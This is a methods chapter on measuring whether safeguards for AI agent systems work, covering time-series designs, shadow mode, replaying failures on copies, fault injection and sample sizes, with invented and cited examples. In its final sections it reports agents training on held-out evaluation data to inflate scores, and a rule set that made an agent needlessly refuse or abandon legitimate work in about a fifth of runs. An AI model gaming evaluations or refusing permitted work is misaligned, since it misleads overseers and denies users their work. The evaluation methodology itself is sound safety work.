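A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate a safeguard's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. An operator with a single system can rule out some of these other explanations by taking more measurements or by choosing when safeguards start, but neither method rules out all of them.

| Addition | Rival explanation it addresses | What it leaves open |
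|---|---|---|
| Many time points (interrupted time series) | Failures were already falling | Another change on the same date |
| An outcome the safeguard should not affect | A change in workload, model or reporting that affects all failures | A change that affects only the targeted failure |
| Several safeguards with staggered start dates | One event that happened to coincide with one start date | Safeguards that also affect each other's targets |
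| Withdrawal and reintroduction | A lasting change that coincided with the start | Effects that persist after withdrawal |
| An outside comparison series | Events that affected other systems too | Changes inside this system |
| Shadow mode | A new way of detecting failures that arrived with the safeguard | How agents respond to being blocked |

### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series, the evaluator measures the outcome at regular intervals before and after the safeguard starts. The earlier measurements show where failures were heading. Extending that trend past the start date gives an estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the safeguard. The usual model is

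Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

Here Y_t is the failure rate in week t, and T0 is the first week with the safeguard. D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

- b0, the level at week 0, where the early trend line begins
- b1, the weekly change before the safeguard
- b2, the step: how far above or below the earlier trend the later trend line starts in week T0
- b3, the change in slope after the safeguard starts
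- e_t, the random deviation in week t

The estimated effect k weeks after T0 is b2 + b3·k.

The following series is invented. A system handles 10,000 tasks a week, and its operator adds a safeguard at the start of week 13.

| Period | Failures per thousand tasks, week by week | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–12 | 21, 19, 20, 18, 16, 18, 19, 17, 15, 14, 16, 14 | 17.3 |
| Weeks 13–24 | 13, 15, 13, 12, 11, 13, 12, 10, 11, 9, 8, 10 | 11.4 |

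The average failure rate fell by 34% (95% interval 29% to 38%). The interval is narrow because there were more than 3,000 failures. A before-and-after comparison would make the safeguard look like a clear success.

Fitting the model by ordinary least squares gives b0 = 20.8, b1 = −0.55, b2 = +0.3 and b3 = +0.08. The failure rate was already falling by about 0.55 per thousand tasks each week. If that trend had continued, weeks 13 to 24 would have averaged 10.7, slightly less than the 11.4 the operator recorded, so the existing trend accounts for the entire apparent benefit. The safeguard may still have had a small effect. The 95% interval for the step runs from −1.7 to +2.3, and a fall of 1.7 would be about 12% of the predicted rate in week 13.

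The term (t − T0) affects how the coefficients should be read. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, printed the model with t·D_t in its place. Their 2020 *Corrigendum* replaced t·D_t because readers could misinterpret the coefficients. Both versions fit the same two lines, but with t·D_t, b2 is the gap between the lines at week 0. In the invented series that gap is −0.8, which looks like an immediate benefit, although the later line starts 0.3 above the earlier trend in week 13.

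Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what form the effect should take. For example, a check that rejects out-of-date writes should produce an immediate step in the measured outcome, while a rule that agents gradually copy into their notes might change only the slope of its trend. An evaluator who tries several forms and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to mistake random fluctuation for an effect.

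Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They estimated from 59 months of data that hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11%, with an interval of 8–14%, assuming an immediate step change. Allowing for the seasons and extra variation in the counts widened the interval to 5–16%. Agent systems have similar cycles, such as quiet weekends and busy month-ends. Italian hospitals had also been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and the model cannot separate the effect of a sudden change in this testing from the effect of the ban.

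#### Autocorrelation and the number of time points

Failure counts in neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, because a difficult project or a wrong note in memory can last for several weeks. The model usually represents this autocorrelation as

e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t,

where w_t is fresh random noise and ρ is the share of last week's deviation that carries over. If ρ is 0.5, the average of a long series is only about as precise as the average of a third as many independent weeks. An analysis that ignores this will report intervals that are too narrow.

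Correcting for autocorrelation is difficult in short series. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated series of 6 to 100 points and analysed them with several standard methods. The estimated steps and slopes were right on average, but the methods underestimated the autocorrelation, so most confidence intervals were still too narrow. The commonly used Durbin–Watson test detected autocorrelation in only 7% of the 48-point series with a true ρ of 0.2.

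The choice of statistical method can also change the conclusion. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether cleaning hospital rooms with bleach reduced infections, with 10 monthly counts before the change and 24 after it. The estimated step was similar across methods, but its p-value ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. They recommend ordinary least squares for series with fewer than 12 points and, for longer ones, restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the autocorrelation with less bias.

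Older rules of thumb range from three to ten points on each side of the start date. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that series with ten points in total gave unreliable results, and advised caution with fewer than 20. With 20 points and a ρ of 0.5, a step had to be about three times as large as the standard deviation of the random noise to have an 80% chance of being detected. Going from 20 to 50 points reduced the required step only slightly but reduced the required change in slope by more than two-thirds. By contrast, *The performance of interrupted time series designs* concludes that the design can work with few time points but is difficult to use with several interventions or a non-linear trend. Both conditions are common in agent systems.

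Linden suggests measuring more often if the study cannot last longer. An operator who counted failures daily would have 20 data points in under three weeks. But each count would include fewer failures, consecutive counts would probably be more alike, and three weeks may be too short to reveal a slow trend.

### An agent that improved between deployments

The main weakness of an interrupted time series is that anything else that changes at T0 looks like an effect of the safeguard. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed one deployed agent for five months and found that its largest improvement came when the developers had recorded no change to the live version. The agent, Zara, conducts tens of thousands of live job interviews a week by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara is a single agent, but the operator of a multi-agent system would face the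 same problem.

Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews on nine aspects, such as conversation structure, delays and audio quality. They scored the recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and expressed it in standard deviations (SD) of the scores across recordings.

Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer helped with one batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 SD lower than A's. This stricter scoring offset the agent's improvement, so the raw average rose by only 0.002 SD a month over the whole study.

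To separate the two, Zhang and Esposito used reviewer fixed effects, modelling each score as

score = level of the batch + severity of the reviewer + noise.

A and B both scored interviews from nine of the batches, so the average difference between them within a batch measures how much stricter B was. Removing that difference gives each batch the level it would have had if A had scored everything. On this scale the index rose by 0.10 SD a month, and by 0.53 SD between the first batch and the last complete one. A's unadjusted scores rose by 0.12 SD a month, so B's arrival does not explain the improvement. But the agent would also have appeared to improve if both reviewers had become more lenient together.

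The developers deployed new versions to the live service on three dates. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each deployment with the two before it. They made the same comparison around the launch of a vendor model that Zara did not use, which should have had no effect. The late-May figure came from a separate search for the largest single shift in level.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Change in the index |
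|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Deployment: new voice model, rewritten speech component and prompt | +0.20 SD |
| 23 April | Vendor launched a model that Zara did not use | +0.02 SD |
| Between 21 May and 1 June | No production deployment | +0.34 SD |
| 16 July | Deployment: next voice model and shorter prompts | 0.00 SD |
| 29 July | Deployment: reconnection limit and question tracker | +0.12 SD |

Each comparison around a single date uses four batches, so it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the change. The index also misses some harm. After the April deployment, the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as sound and picture badly out of sync, rose by 4.7 percentage points even though the index improved.

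The largest shift came about seven weeks after the most recent production deployment, the one in April, and more than six weeks before the next. Zhang and Esposito consider several explanations:

- The April deployment took several batches to show its full effect.
- Somebody changed configuration, infrastructure or prompts kept outside the code repository.
- The vendor updated the model it served under the same name.
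- The mix of interviews changed. The share for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

The change log could not help distinguish between these explanations because it covered only the code repository and would have no entry for a change to outside configuration or the vendor's model. The recordings had no identifier for the job or the candidate, so nobody could check whether the two batches contained the same kinds of interview. Storing the configuration and job type with each recording would have helped. Running a fixed set of test interviews with every batch would also have shown whether the agent itself had changed.

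If micro1 had switched on a safeguard in the last week of May, an analyst using an interrupted time series would have attributed to it an improvement larger than the change around any of the three deployments. The trend line would also have been misleading, because the agent had changed in a few steps, not gradually. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for jumps at the deployments and in late May, they found no clear sign of further movement in the index. They estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's level would be as large as the change in April, though the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

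### An outcome the safeguard should not affect

An evaluator can check for such hidden changes by tracking a second outcome that the safeguard should not affect but that otherwise has the same causes as the first. Zhang and Esposito made a similar comparison with support tickets. Between May and September, tickets about interviews rose by about 4% a month, which could suggest that the agent was getting worse. But tickets about technical issues, from the same users and through the same support system, rose faster. Relative to those, interview tickets fell by 10% a month.

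The result depends on the choice of second outcome. Interview tickets fell by 23% a month relative to all the remaining ticket types, but Zhang and Esposito consider that figure too large because the firm was still introducing new ticket categories. An operator should therefore choose the second outcome in advance and find out why it changed.

For the software team's check on out-of-date writes, a suitable second outcome might be wrong facts stated by agents. Suppose overwritten files fall from 20 to 8 while wrong facts fall from 30 to 24. If whatever reduced the wrong facts also reduced overwriting by the same proportion, the remaining ratio is

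(8/20) / (24/30) = 0.5,

a fall of 50% instead of 60%. A change in the number of tasks would cancel out because both kinds of failure come from the same work. But the second outcome adds its own random variation. The 95% interval for overwritten files alone runs from 0.18 to 0.91, while the one for the adjusted ratio runs from 0.19 to 1.33. The data no longer rule out a check with no effect.

The second outcome must be unaffected by the check. An agent that rereads a file after a rejected write may also correct a wrong fact in it. The check would then reduce wrong facts too, and the adjustment would understate the check's benefit. The method also cannot detect another change that affects only the targeted failure, such as an update to the software that manages the shared files.

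### Staggered start dates

An operator who plans several safeguards can start them at different times. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe this multiple baseline design for interventions that begin in different places on different dates. In a single system, the operator can use different kinds of failure instead of different places. For example, the operator could introduce the write check in week 5, a check on quoted facts in week 9 and a limit on deletion commands in week 13. If each kind of failure falls only when its own safeguard starts, a coincidence would have to happen three times, each time affecting only the failure that the new safeguard targets.

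Choosing the start dates at random is better. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, new documentation checks started on three different dates, but each was a response to failures that had just appeared, so regression to the mean could produce a fall in failures after each one. *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* describes a version in which clinics or schools start in random order. According to the guide, a change that consistently follows each start, but never precedes it, is strong evidence of causation.

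Randomising the dates also allows a test of whether the fall could be due to chance. The evaluator calculates the average fall after the three actual start dates, repeats the calculation for every other possible set of dates, and checks how often the result is at least as large as the actual one. If only the order of three safeguards is random, there are six possibilities, so even if the actual order gives the largest fall, there is a one-in-six chance of that happening by luck. If each safeguard gets a different random week out of twelve, there are 1,320 possibilities.

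The design works poorly when one safeguard affects several kinds of failure. A limit on deletion commands could also prevent some overwriting, so overwriting would start to fall before the write check began. Staggering a single change across groups of users doesn't work either if the groups share one agent. Zhang and Esposito considered introducing evaluation to different parts of micro1's business at different times, but any repair to Zara would have reached all of them at once.

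### Withdrawing a safeguard and bringing it back

Lopez Bernal and colleagues also mention a design in which the intervention starts and later stops. If failures fall when the safeguard starts, rise when the operator removes it and fall again when it returns, a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. One such sequence is still weak evidence. With four periods that are otherwise alike, the two with the safeguard would have the two lowest failure rates by chance one time in six. With six periods, three of them with the safeguard, the chance is one in 20. Switching at random times would strengthen the design.

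Removing a safeguard exposes people to the harm it may be preventing. This can be acceptable for a formatting check whose failures somebody can correct in a minute, but not for a check that stops agents from sending out private records, especially if the people in those records have not agreed to the experiment. The operator should decide in advance how many failures will end the withdrawal early, and tell the people who rely on the system that the safeguard is off. An accidental outage can provide similar evidence without anyone choosing to take the risk, if whatever caused the outage did not also affect the failures.

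Agents can also carry the effect of a safeguard into the period after its removal. After a check rejects several of its writes, an agent may save a note to reread files before changing them. If the operator then removes the check, the agent will keep rereading files and the failure rate may stay low. The check would then seem to have had no effect, even though it caused the improvement. Removing a check can also exaggerate its benefit. If people stopped inspecting files because they trusted the check, the failure rate after its removal may be higher than it was before the check existed.

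These effects may take a long time to fade, because a note in memory does not expire by itself. The operator could restore the agents' memory to its state before the safeguard, but this would also delete everything else they had learned since then and create another difference between the periods. Withdrawal therefore works best for safeguards that leave few traces, such as a filter whose decisions the agents never see.

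### Outside comparison series

Another system can show what would have happened without the safeguard, even if the operator does not control it. In the simplest version, difference in differences, the evaluator subtracts the change in the comparison system from the change in the system with the safeguard. Suppose failures per thousand tasks fall from 20 to 10 in the team's system and from 16 to 12 in another department's system, which uses the same model but has no check. The estimated effect is

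(10 − 20) − (12 − 16) = −6.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the check the team's rate would also have fallen by 4, to 16. If outside events instead reduced failures by the same percentage everywhere, the team's rate would have fallen by a quarter, to 15, and the estimated effect would be −5. The evaluator should choose between these two assumptions before seeing the results.

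With several earlier measurements, the evaluator can see whether the two series moved together before the safeguard. *The use of segmented regression for evaluation of an interrupted time series* explains that an interrupted time series with a comparison group allows their trends to differ. This design assumes instead that any later change in the comparison series would also have occurred in the other series without the safeguard. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several ways of including a comparison series on simulated data and found that analysts often cannot detect diverging trends. The most robust of these methods was to subtract one series from the other at each time point and fit an interrupted time series to the differences, with a flexible curve for time.

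A good comparison system is exposed to the same outside events as the system with the safeguard. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* examines a health reform that applied only to England. The candidates for comparison were the other three nations of the United Kingdom, which have similar populations and health systems. Northern Ireland lacked equivalent data, and the study used Scotland rather than Wales because Scotland's earlier figures were more stable. It also reports the results with Wales so that readers can see whether the choice mattered.

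Comparing an agent system with another that uses the same model from the same provider would reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the team's own work or prompts. Comparing it with a test version of the same system can be misleading. Zhang and Esposito compared Zara's live version with its test version around the July deployment and found a difference of 0.10 SD. They did not treat this as the effect of the evaluation programme, partly because the test version receives changes first and so is not an untreated comparison.

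If no single system is similar enough, the evaluator can construct a synthetic control, a weighted average of several systems. Suppose the team's system has a rate of 12 and two other systems have rates of 8 and 20. Weighting the first of these by two-thirds and the second by one-third gives a synthetic rate of 12. If their rates later fall to 7.5 and 15, the synthetic rate falls to 10. If the team's rate falls to 7 over the same period, the evaluator subtracts the synthetic control's fall of 2 from the team's fall of 5 and counts a reduction of 3.

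The weighted average should follow the team's system through a long series of ups and downs before the safeguard starts, because matching a single number is easy and proves little. *Practice facilitation to implement stepped care for unhealthy alcohol use*, the protocol for a study in HIV clinics, notes that the strength of the method depends mainly on this match and not on the number of comparison sites. Few operators publish failure rates, let alone rates recorded under similar rules and with similar detection effort, so for now this method will mostly suit organisations that run many systems of their own.

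### Shadow mode

A safeguard in shadow mode logs which live actions it would have blocked, but doesn't block any. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses shadow mode for a safeguard on its customer-facing agents. A language model checks each user request and agent response against a list of what the agent is supposed to do, then allows or blocks it. New rules first run in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and staff examine the cases where the new and current rules give different results. If the new rules pass, Uber enforces them on a limited scale before making them fully active. It can restore the old rules if something goes wrong.

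Shadow mode gives the evaluator a baseline from the same detector. For the software team, a month in shadow mode would show how often out-of-date writes occurred before the check started rejecting them.

A count of flagged actions can include legitimate actions and miss some failures. On test messages, Pal and colleagues found that the best version of the safeguard wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of those it should have blocked. If 100 of 10,000 live messages broke the rules, a safeguard with these error rates would flag about 95 of them and about 356 legitimate messages, so about a fifth of the flags would be correct. In live use, Pal and colleagues report error rates below 1% for wrongful blocks and below 2% for wrongful approvals. If the rates were exactly 1% and 2%, about half of the flags in this example would be correct.

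Pal and colleagues therefore do not treat block rates, or disagreements between the new and current rules, as error rates. A stronger model judges unlabelled live messages without seeing the safeguard's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the safeguard disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Even an accurate shadow count can't show how much harm the safeguard would prevent, because it measures only detection and nobody has yet seen how the agents respond to being blocked. Suppose the software team's check flags 40 out-of-date writes in a week of shadow mode. All 40 go through, and ten of them damage a file. The other 30 are harmless, for example because the changes affect different parts of the file. Blocking could therefore have prevented at most ten damaged files that week.

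Suppose the team switches blocking on and the same ten situations arise. In five of them, the agent rereads the file and makes its change correctly. In three, the agent saves its version under a new name, so other agents start to work from conflicting copies. In the last two, the agent leaves its task unfinished. The check has prevented ten damaged files but caused five new problems. Its log may also show 60 blocked writes instead of 40, because some agents retry the same write several times.

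Blocking also changes what happens later in a run. If an agent overwrites a shared plan while the check is in shadow mode, other agents may act on the new version and trigger six more flags. Those six actions might never have occurred if the check had blocked the first write, so counting all seven flags would overstate the number of separate problems. Counting only the first flag in each chain of related actions avoids this, but does not show what the agents would have done after a block.

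To measure the benefit, the team has to compare harm during shadow mode with harm during enforcement, using the same definition of harm in both periods. That definition should include damaged files, conflicting copies and unfinished tasks. This is still a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weaknesses as any other.

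## Testing a safeguard on copies of the system

An operator who can copy the system can give the same situation to two copies, one with the safeguard and one without, and so avoid the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. The situation can be one that led to a past failure or one the operator creates by deliberately introducing a fault.

### How a replay works

Suppose the software team wants to know whether its check on out-of-date writes would have prevented one particular overwrite. A replay takes five steps:

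1. Restore the files, memory and messages as they were just before the failure.
2. Make two isolated copies that differ only in the check.
3. Hide which copy has the check from the agents and from whoever grades the results.
4. Run the original task several times in each copy.
5. Confirm, for each run, that an agent actually tried to write to a file that had changed.

Restoring an earlier state is easy for a folder of text files under version control. For other systems, *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that repeats every recorded action from the initial state and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte before changing anything. This works only if the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) adds that the state to restore includes running processes and the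 history the agent can see. It recommends that replay studies measure how closely a restored run matches the live one, which the studies it reviews do not report.

Timing also matters when a system has several agents. An agent may have overwritten a file only because another agent changed it ten seconds earlier. If the copy runs on a faster machine, this conflict may never occur.

Extra runs do not correct a bad restoration. If the restored copy lacks a message that the agents had received, every run will lack that message. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging more samples cannot generally remove a systematic shift.

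The test needs a copy without the safeguard, even though the outcome of the original run is already known. A failure that occurs in 20% of attempts will be absent from about 80% of replays even if the safeguard does nothing, so comparing a replay that includes the safeguard with the original failure would make a useless safeguard look effective. *ReplayRCA* uses a placebo for the same reason. It repeats the agent's original action through the same restore-and-continue procedure to measure how often the outcome changes anyway.

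It takes some care to hide from agents and graders which copies have the safeguard. A recent log entry about a new check may lead an agent to work more carefully. Graders may be more lenient towards runs they know had the safeguard. If the check leaves error messages in the trace, the team can give graders only the final files.

The last step is to separate runs in which the check had something to act on from those in which it did not. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for attacks that persist in an agent's memory or tools, records how far each attack got and reports unfinished runs separately, never counting them as safe. The team should treat runs that end before any agent writes to the file the same way. It can then compare only the runs that reached an out-of-date write, because the check has no effect before that point. The same comparison would be unfair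 for a written rule, which can influence which runs get that far, much as the length of a task influenced which of Deng's tasks received a warning.

### Five failures from one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five failures from the personal repository, three times in each copy, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both copies had the same neutral message in their version history, so an agent could not tell from the history whether its copy had the fix. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total.

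| Past failure | Safeguard | Failures without it | Failures with it | Did the runs test the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent wrote no dash |
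| Destructive reset of the repository | Guard script | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent never tried one |
| Greatly overestimated running time | Written rule | No result | No result | No, the agent declined the task |

In the first task, the agent had to add a new instruction file. Without the check, it left one or two counts elsewhere out of date in every run. With the check, its first attempt to save the work failed, and the error message listed the lines to correct. The agent corrected them and saved again.

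All three finished runs in the copy without the check failed, and neither of the two finished runs in the copy with the check did. If the check had no effect, any three of the five runs were equally likely to be the failures. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and only one matches this result, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. If each copy had finished four runs, with all four failing without the check and none failing with it, the p-value would have been 1 in 70. The traces are better evidence than the p-value because they show the check rejecting the outdated counts and the agent then correcting them.

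The declined runs came from a mistake in the restoration. The copies contained old deadlines, but the agent read the date from the computer's clock, which showed 19 October 2026. The deadlines therefore looked very close. Another rule in the repository required agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near, so the agent declined all six runs of the time-estimate task and one run of the first task. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends giving the copies a false clock in future.

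### When a failure does not return

Three of the failures did not occur in either copy. The copies may have used a better model, the reconstruction may have lacked the original trigger, or the failures may have been absent by chance. A failure that occurs once in 20 attempts on average has an 86% chance of not occurring in three runs.

Replaying the task with the original model can help separate these explanations. If the old model fails and the new one does not, over enough runs, the reconstruction is good enough and the model has probably improved. If neither fails, the reconstruction is suspect. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried two older Claude models on the letter task. Without the check, one put the forbidden dash into one letter out of three, so the reconstructed task can produce the failure. But the original failures happened on Claude Opus models and in another vendor's agent tool, and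 the main replay used neither. A change of model therefore does not necessarily mean that models have improved over time.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests replaying old failures after each model upgrade and retiring rules that no longer make a difference. This is a sensible way to find candidates for removal, but three runs without a failure are not enough to justify removing a safeguard. By the formula behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The replays provide even less evidence about the guard script, because no run reached a destructive command. In live sessions, the script had blocked 13 recursive deletions.

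### A written rule in 192 replays

Takase's calligraphy business used replays to test whether a rule in a model's context makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake. The experiment gave a small, a medium and a frontier model moments from real conversations in which an agent had failed, with and without the relevant rule. Two raters from different model families judged the 192 results without knowing which had included the rule. The more capable models failed less often, though the improvement levelled off at the top. The strongest model failed 9% of the time without the rule and 3% with it.

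Takase warns that these percentages come from small counts. If the business spread the 192 replays evenly over the six combinations of model and condition, each combination had 32, so 9% is three failures and 3% is one. If the rule had no effect, at least three of the four failures would still fall in the condition without it about 31% of the time.

The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *A Rule at the Top of the Prompt* (2026), Takase Studios' later note on its replays, reports that the judges accepted replies that left out the unverified detail, hedged it, refused or asked a question. The share of replies that repeated the original mistake exactly did not change significantly. A rule could therefore lower the failure rate by making the model word its answers more cautiously, without making it check anything. To find out whether the rule leads to more checking,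 Takase Studios would need replays in which the model has tools and the log shows whether it used them to check.

### Creating the fault on purpose

Replay needs a past failure. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication failures between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. In fault injection, the evaluator instead introduces the fault deliberately and observes what follows. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can alter messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It records matching traces for runs with and without the fault but does not yet cover faults in memory or coordination.

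The software team could have a script rename a function after an agent has read the file but before the agent writes its changes. Every run would then contain a collision, so the team would need far fewer runs. In live use, the team would need about 3,300 tasks in each period to detect a check that halves the failure rate. If the planned collision damaged the program in 80% of runs without the check and 40% with it, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 20 runs in each copy.

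These percentages describe what happens once a collision occurs. To estimate how many failures the check prevents in live work, the team also needs to know how often collisions occur there. It could learn this by running the check in shadow mode.

A planted fault can also fail to test what the tester intended. Suppose a tester puts a false statement into a file to find out whether an agent will keep relying on it after seeing evidence against it. The agent decides whether and when to look at that evidence, and a run tests this only if the agent saw the evidence before it first used the statement. *SSCBench* (2026) applied this condition to 1,191 runs with planted faults, across five agent configurations, and found that it materially affected the results.

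### A controlled test in a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of computers, called a cluster. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) studies an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in such a cluster. Before it acts, the agent searches its reports on past incidents and reads the most similar ones. The paper examines whether these reports improve the agent's repairs.

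An earlier analysis of a month of live work had found a 19% improvement when the search returned relevant reports. But relevant reports existed only if the agent had already dealt with a similar incident. The analysis therefore compared familiar problems with new ones, and the agent might have done better on the familiar ones even without reading the reports.

Odmark and colleagues then ran a controlled test with three injected faults: a missing key in a stored secret, a processor limit that was too low, and a faulty application readiness check. They tested each fault 20 times with the reports and 20 times without them. Each run could score up to 1 point: 0.2 for detecting the fault, 0.3 for diagnosing it correctly, 0.3 for repairing it and 0.2 for causing no new damage.

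#### Making sure that off means off

For the runs without reports, Odmark and colleagues left the search running but replaced the numbers it uses to compare incidents with meaningless ones. A similarity threshold then discarded every result, so the agent saw no reports. Giving the agent randomly chosen reports would not have shown how it performs without any, because irrelevant reports might mislead it and make the real ones look helpful by comparison.

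The safeguard also has to work in the runs that are supposed to have it. An early version of the search sometimes returned few or no reports when dozens should have matched. Odmark and colleagues noticed this because search results differed too much between runs that should have been identical. If they had missed it, some of the runs "with reports" would have had none, and the test would have understated the safeguard's benefit.

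They also separate the agent's mistakes from failures of the test equipment, such as not injecting the intended fault, and exclude the equipment failures from the results. Evaluators who do this should report how many runs they excluded in each condition, because a safeguard that crashes the test more often could look better than it is if its worst runs are left out.

#### A decision rule fixed in advance

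Before the first run, Odmark and colleagues wrote down how they would act on each possible result. If at least two of the three faults showed a significant gain, they would continue developing the search as planned. If only one did and the other two also improved, but not significantly, they would release a limited version. If the overall effect was zero or negative, they would invest elsewhere. If the search had no real effect, two or more significant gains would occur by chance in only about one in 500 experiments.

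| Injected fault | Early estimate, 3 runs per condition | Controlled test, 20 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key | +0.11 | +0.058, significant |
| Processor limit too low | +0.17 | +0.091, not significant |
| Faulty readiness test | +0.14 | −0.032, not significant |
| All three together | – | +0.039, not significant |

The pooled result compares 60 runs in each condition. Its 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.02 to +0.10. Comparing the conditions within each fault before pooling removes differences in difficulty between the faults and narrows the interval to about 0.00 to +0.08. The test therefore rules out a large average benefit on these faults, but not a modest one.

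Odmark and colleagues treated this as the middle outcome and chose the limited release. Strictly, their rule did not cover this case, because the result for the third fault tended in the opposite direction. Such a rule should give exactly one decision for every possible combination of results.

The average of +0.039 also hides differences between faults. In 360 further runs, the reports again raised scores for the missing key by 0.08 to 0.11. For the processor limit, scores were slightly lower with the reports at every setting, although none of these differences was significant. Most of the reports that the search returned for this fault were about memory shortages, and the agent applied the memory remedy to a processor problem. An operator could keep the reports for the first kind of fault and withhold them for the second. All of these results come from one agent on a single cluster.

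### How many runs a comparison needs

The early estimates averaged +0.14, more than three times the result of the controlled test. With three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.16, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

0.16 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.13,

so an estimate of +0.17 is hardly distinguishable from zero. When Odmark and colleagues repeated the processor test with 40 runs per condition, the estimate changed sign, to −0.031. For another fault, an early gain of 0.41 fell to 0.003. The three early runs without reports had happened to time out. Anyone who follows up only the most striking early results should expect them to shrink, for the same reason that bad weeks tend to be followed by better ones.

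In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation on a single task. They gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They then scored each program on a hidden set of a million flights by AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Three agents each attempted the task 52 times with a smaller model and 52 times with a larger one from the same family.

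The larger model was better by 0.0091 on average, about seven standard errors from zero. But the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0104, so two runs of the same model typically differed by more than the average difference between the models. If a team ran each model once, the smaller model would appear better 28% of the time.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

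16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)².

The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference makes the required number of runs four times as large:

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Difference | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller model | 0.0104 | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents on the larger model | 0.0104 | 0.0067 | 39 |
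| Two agents on the smaller model | 0.0104 | 0.0039 | 113 |
| Success rate on 500 coding tasks | 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 |
| Success rate on 500 coding tasks | 1.5 points | 1 point | 36 |

The last two rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues. Each of their runs covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts in each condition.

The evaluator can estimate the standard deviation in the formula from a few pilot runs without the safeguard. The difference should be the smallest one that would change the operator's decision, not the one seen in the pilot runs, because small samples often exaggerate differences.

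Pilot runs also show which tasks are worth repeating. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identically configured runs of a coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A case that the agent always passes can show that a safeguard does harm, but not that it helps. Replay is most efficient for failures that recur reliably. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs in each copy.

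Repeating one task many times gives a precise answer about that task only. Fifty replays of the same overwrite would show whether the check prevents that overwrite, but ten different overwrites with five runs each would give better evidence about collisions in general. The analysis should then treat each of the ten situations, rather than each run, as the independent unit, because runs from the same starting point tend to end alike.

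### Counting the harm a safeguard does

Harmful behaviour can go unnoticed when a run scores well. In one part of the flight-delay study, ten of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. A safeguard that prevented such violations would have lowered the best scores even though it worked as intended.

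A safeguard can also reduce the failures it targets but cause others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived 15 written rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. One rule forbids weakening a failing test unless that is part of the task. They then gave a coding agent 100 new tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same repository.

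| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Completed all legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) |
| Needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (+12.7 to +26.7) |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (+5.3 to +21.7) |

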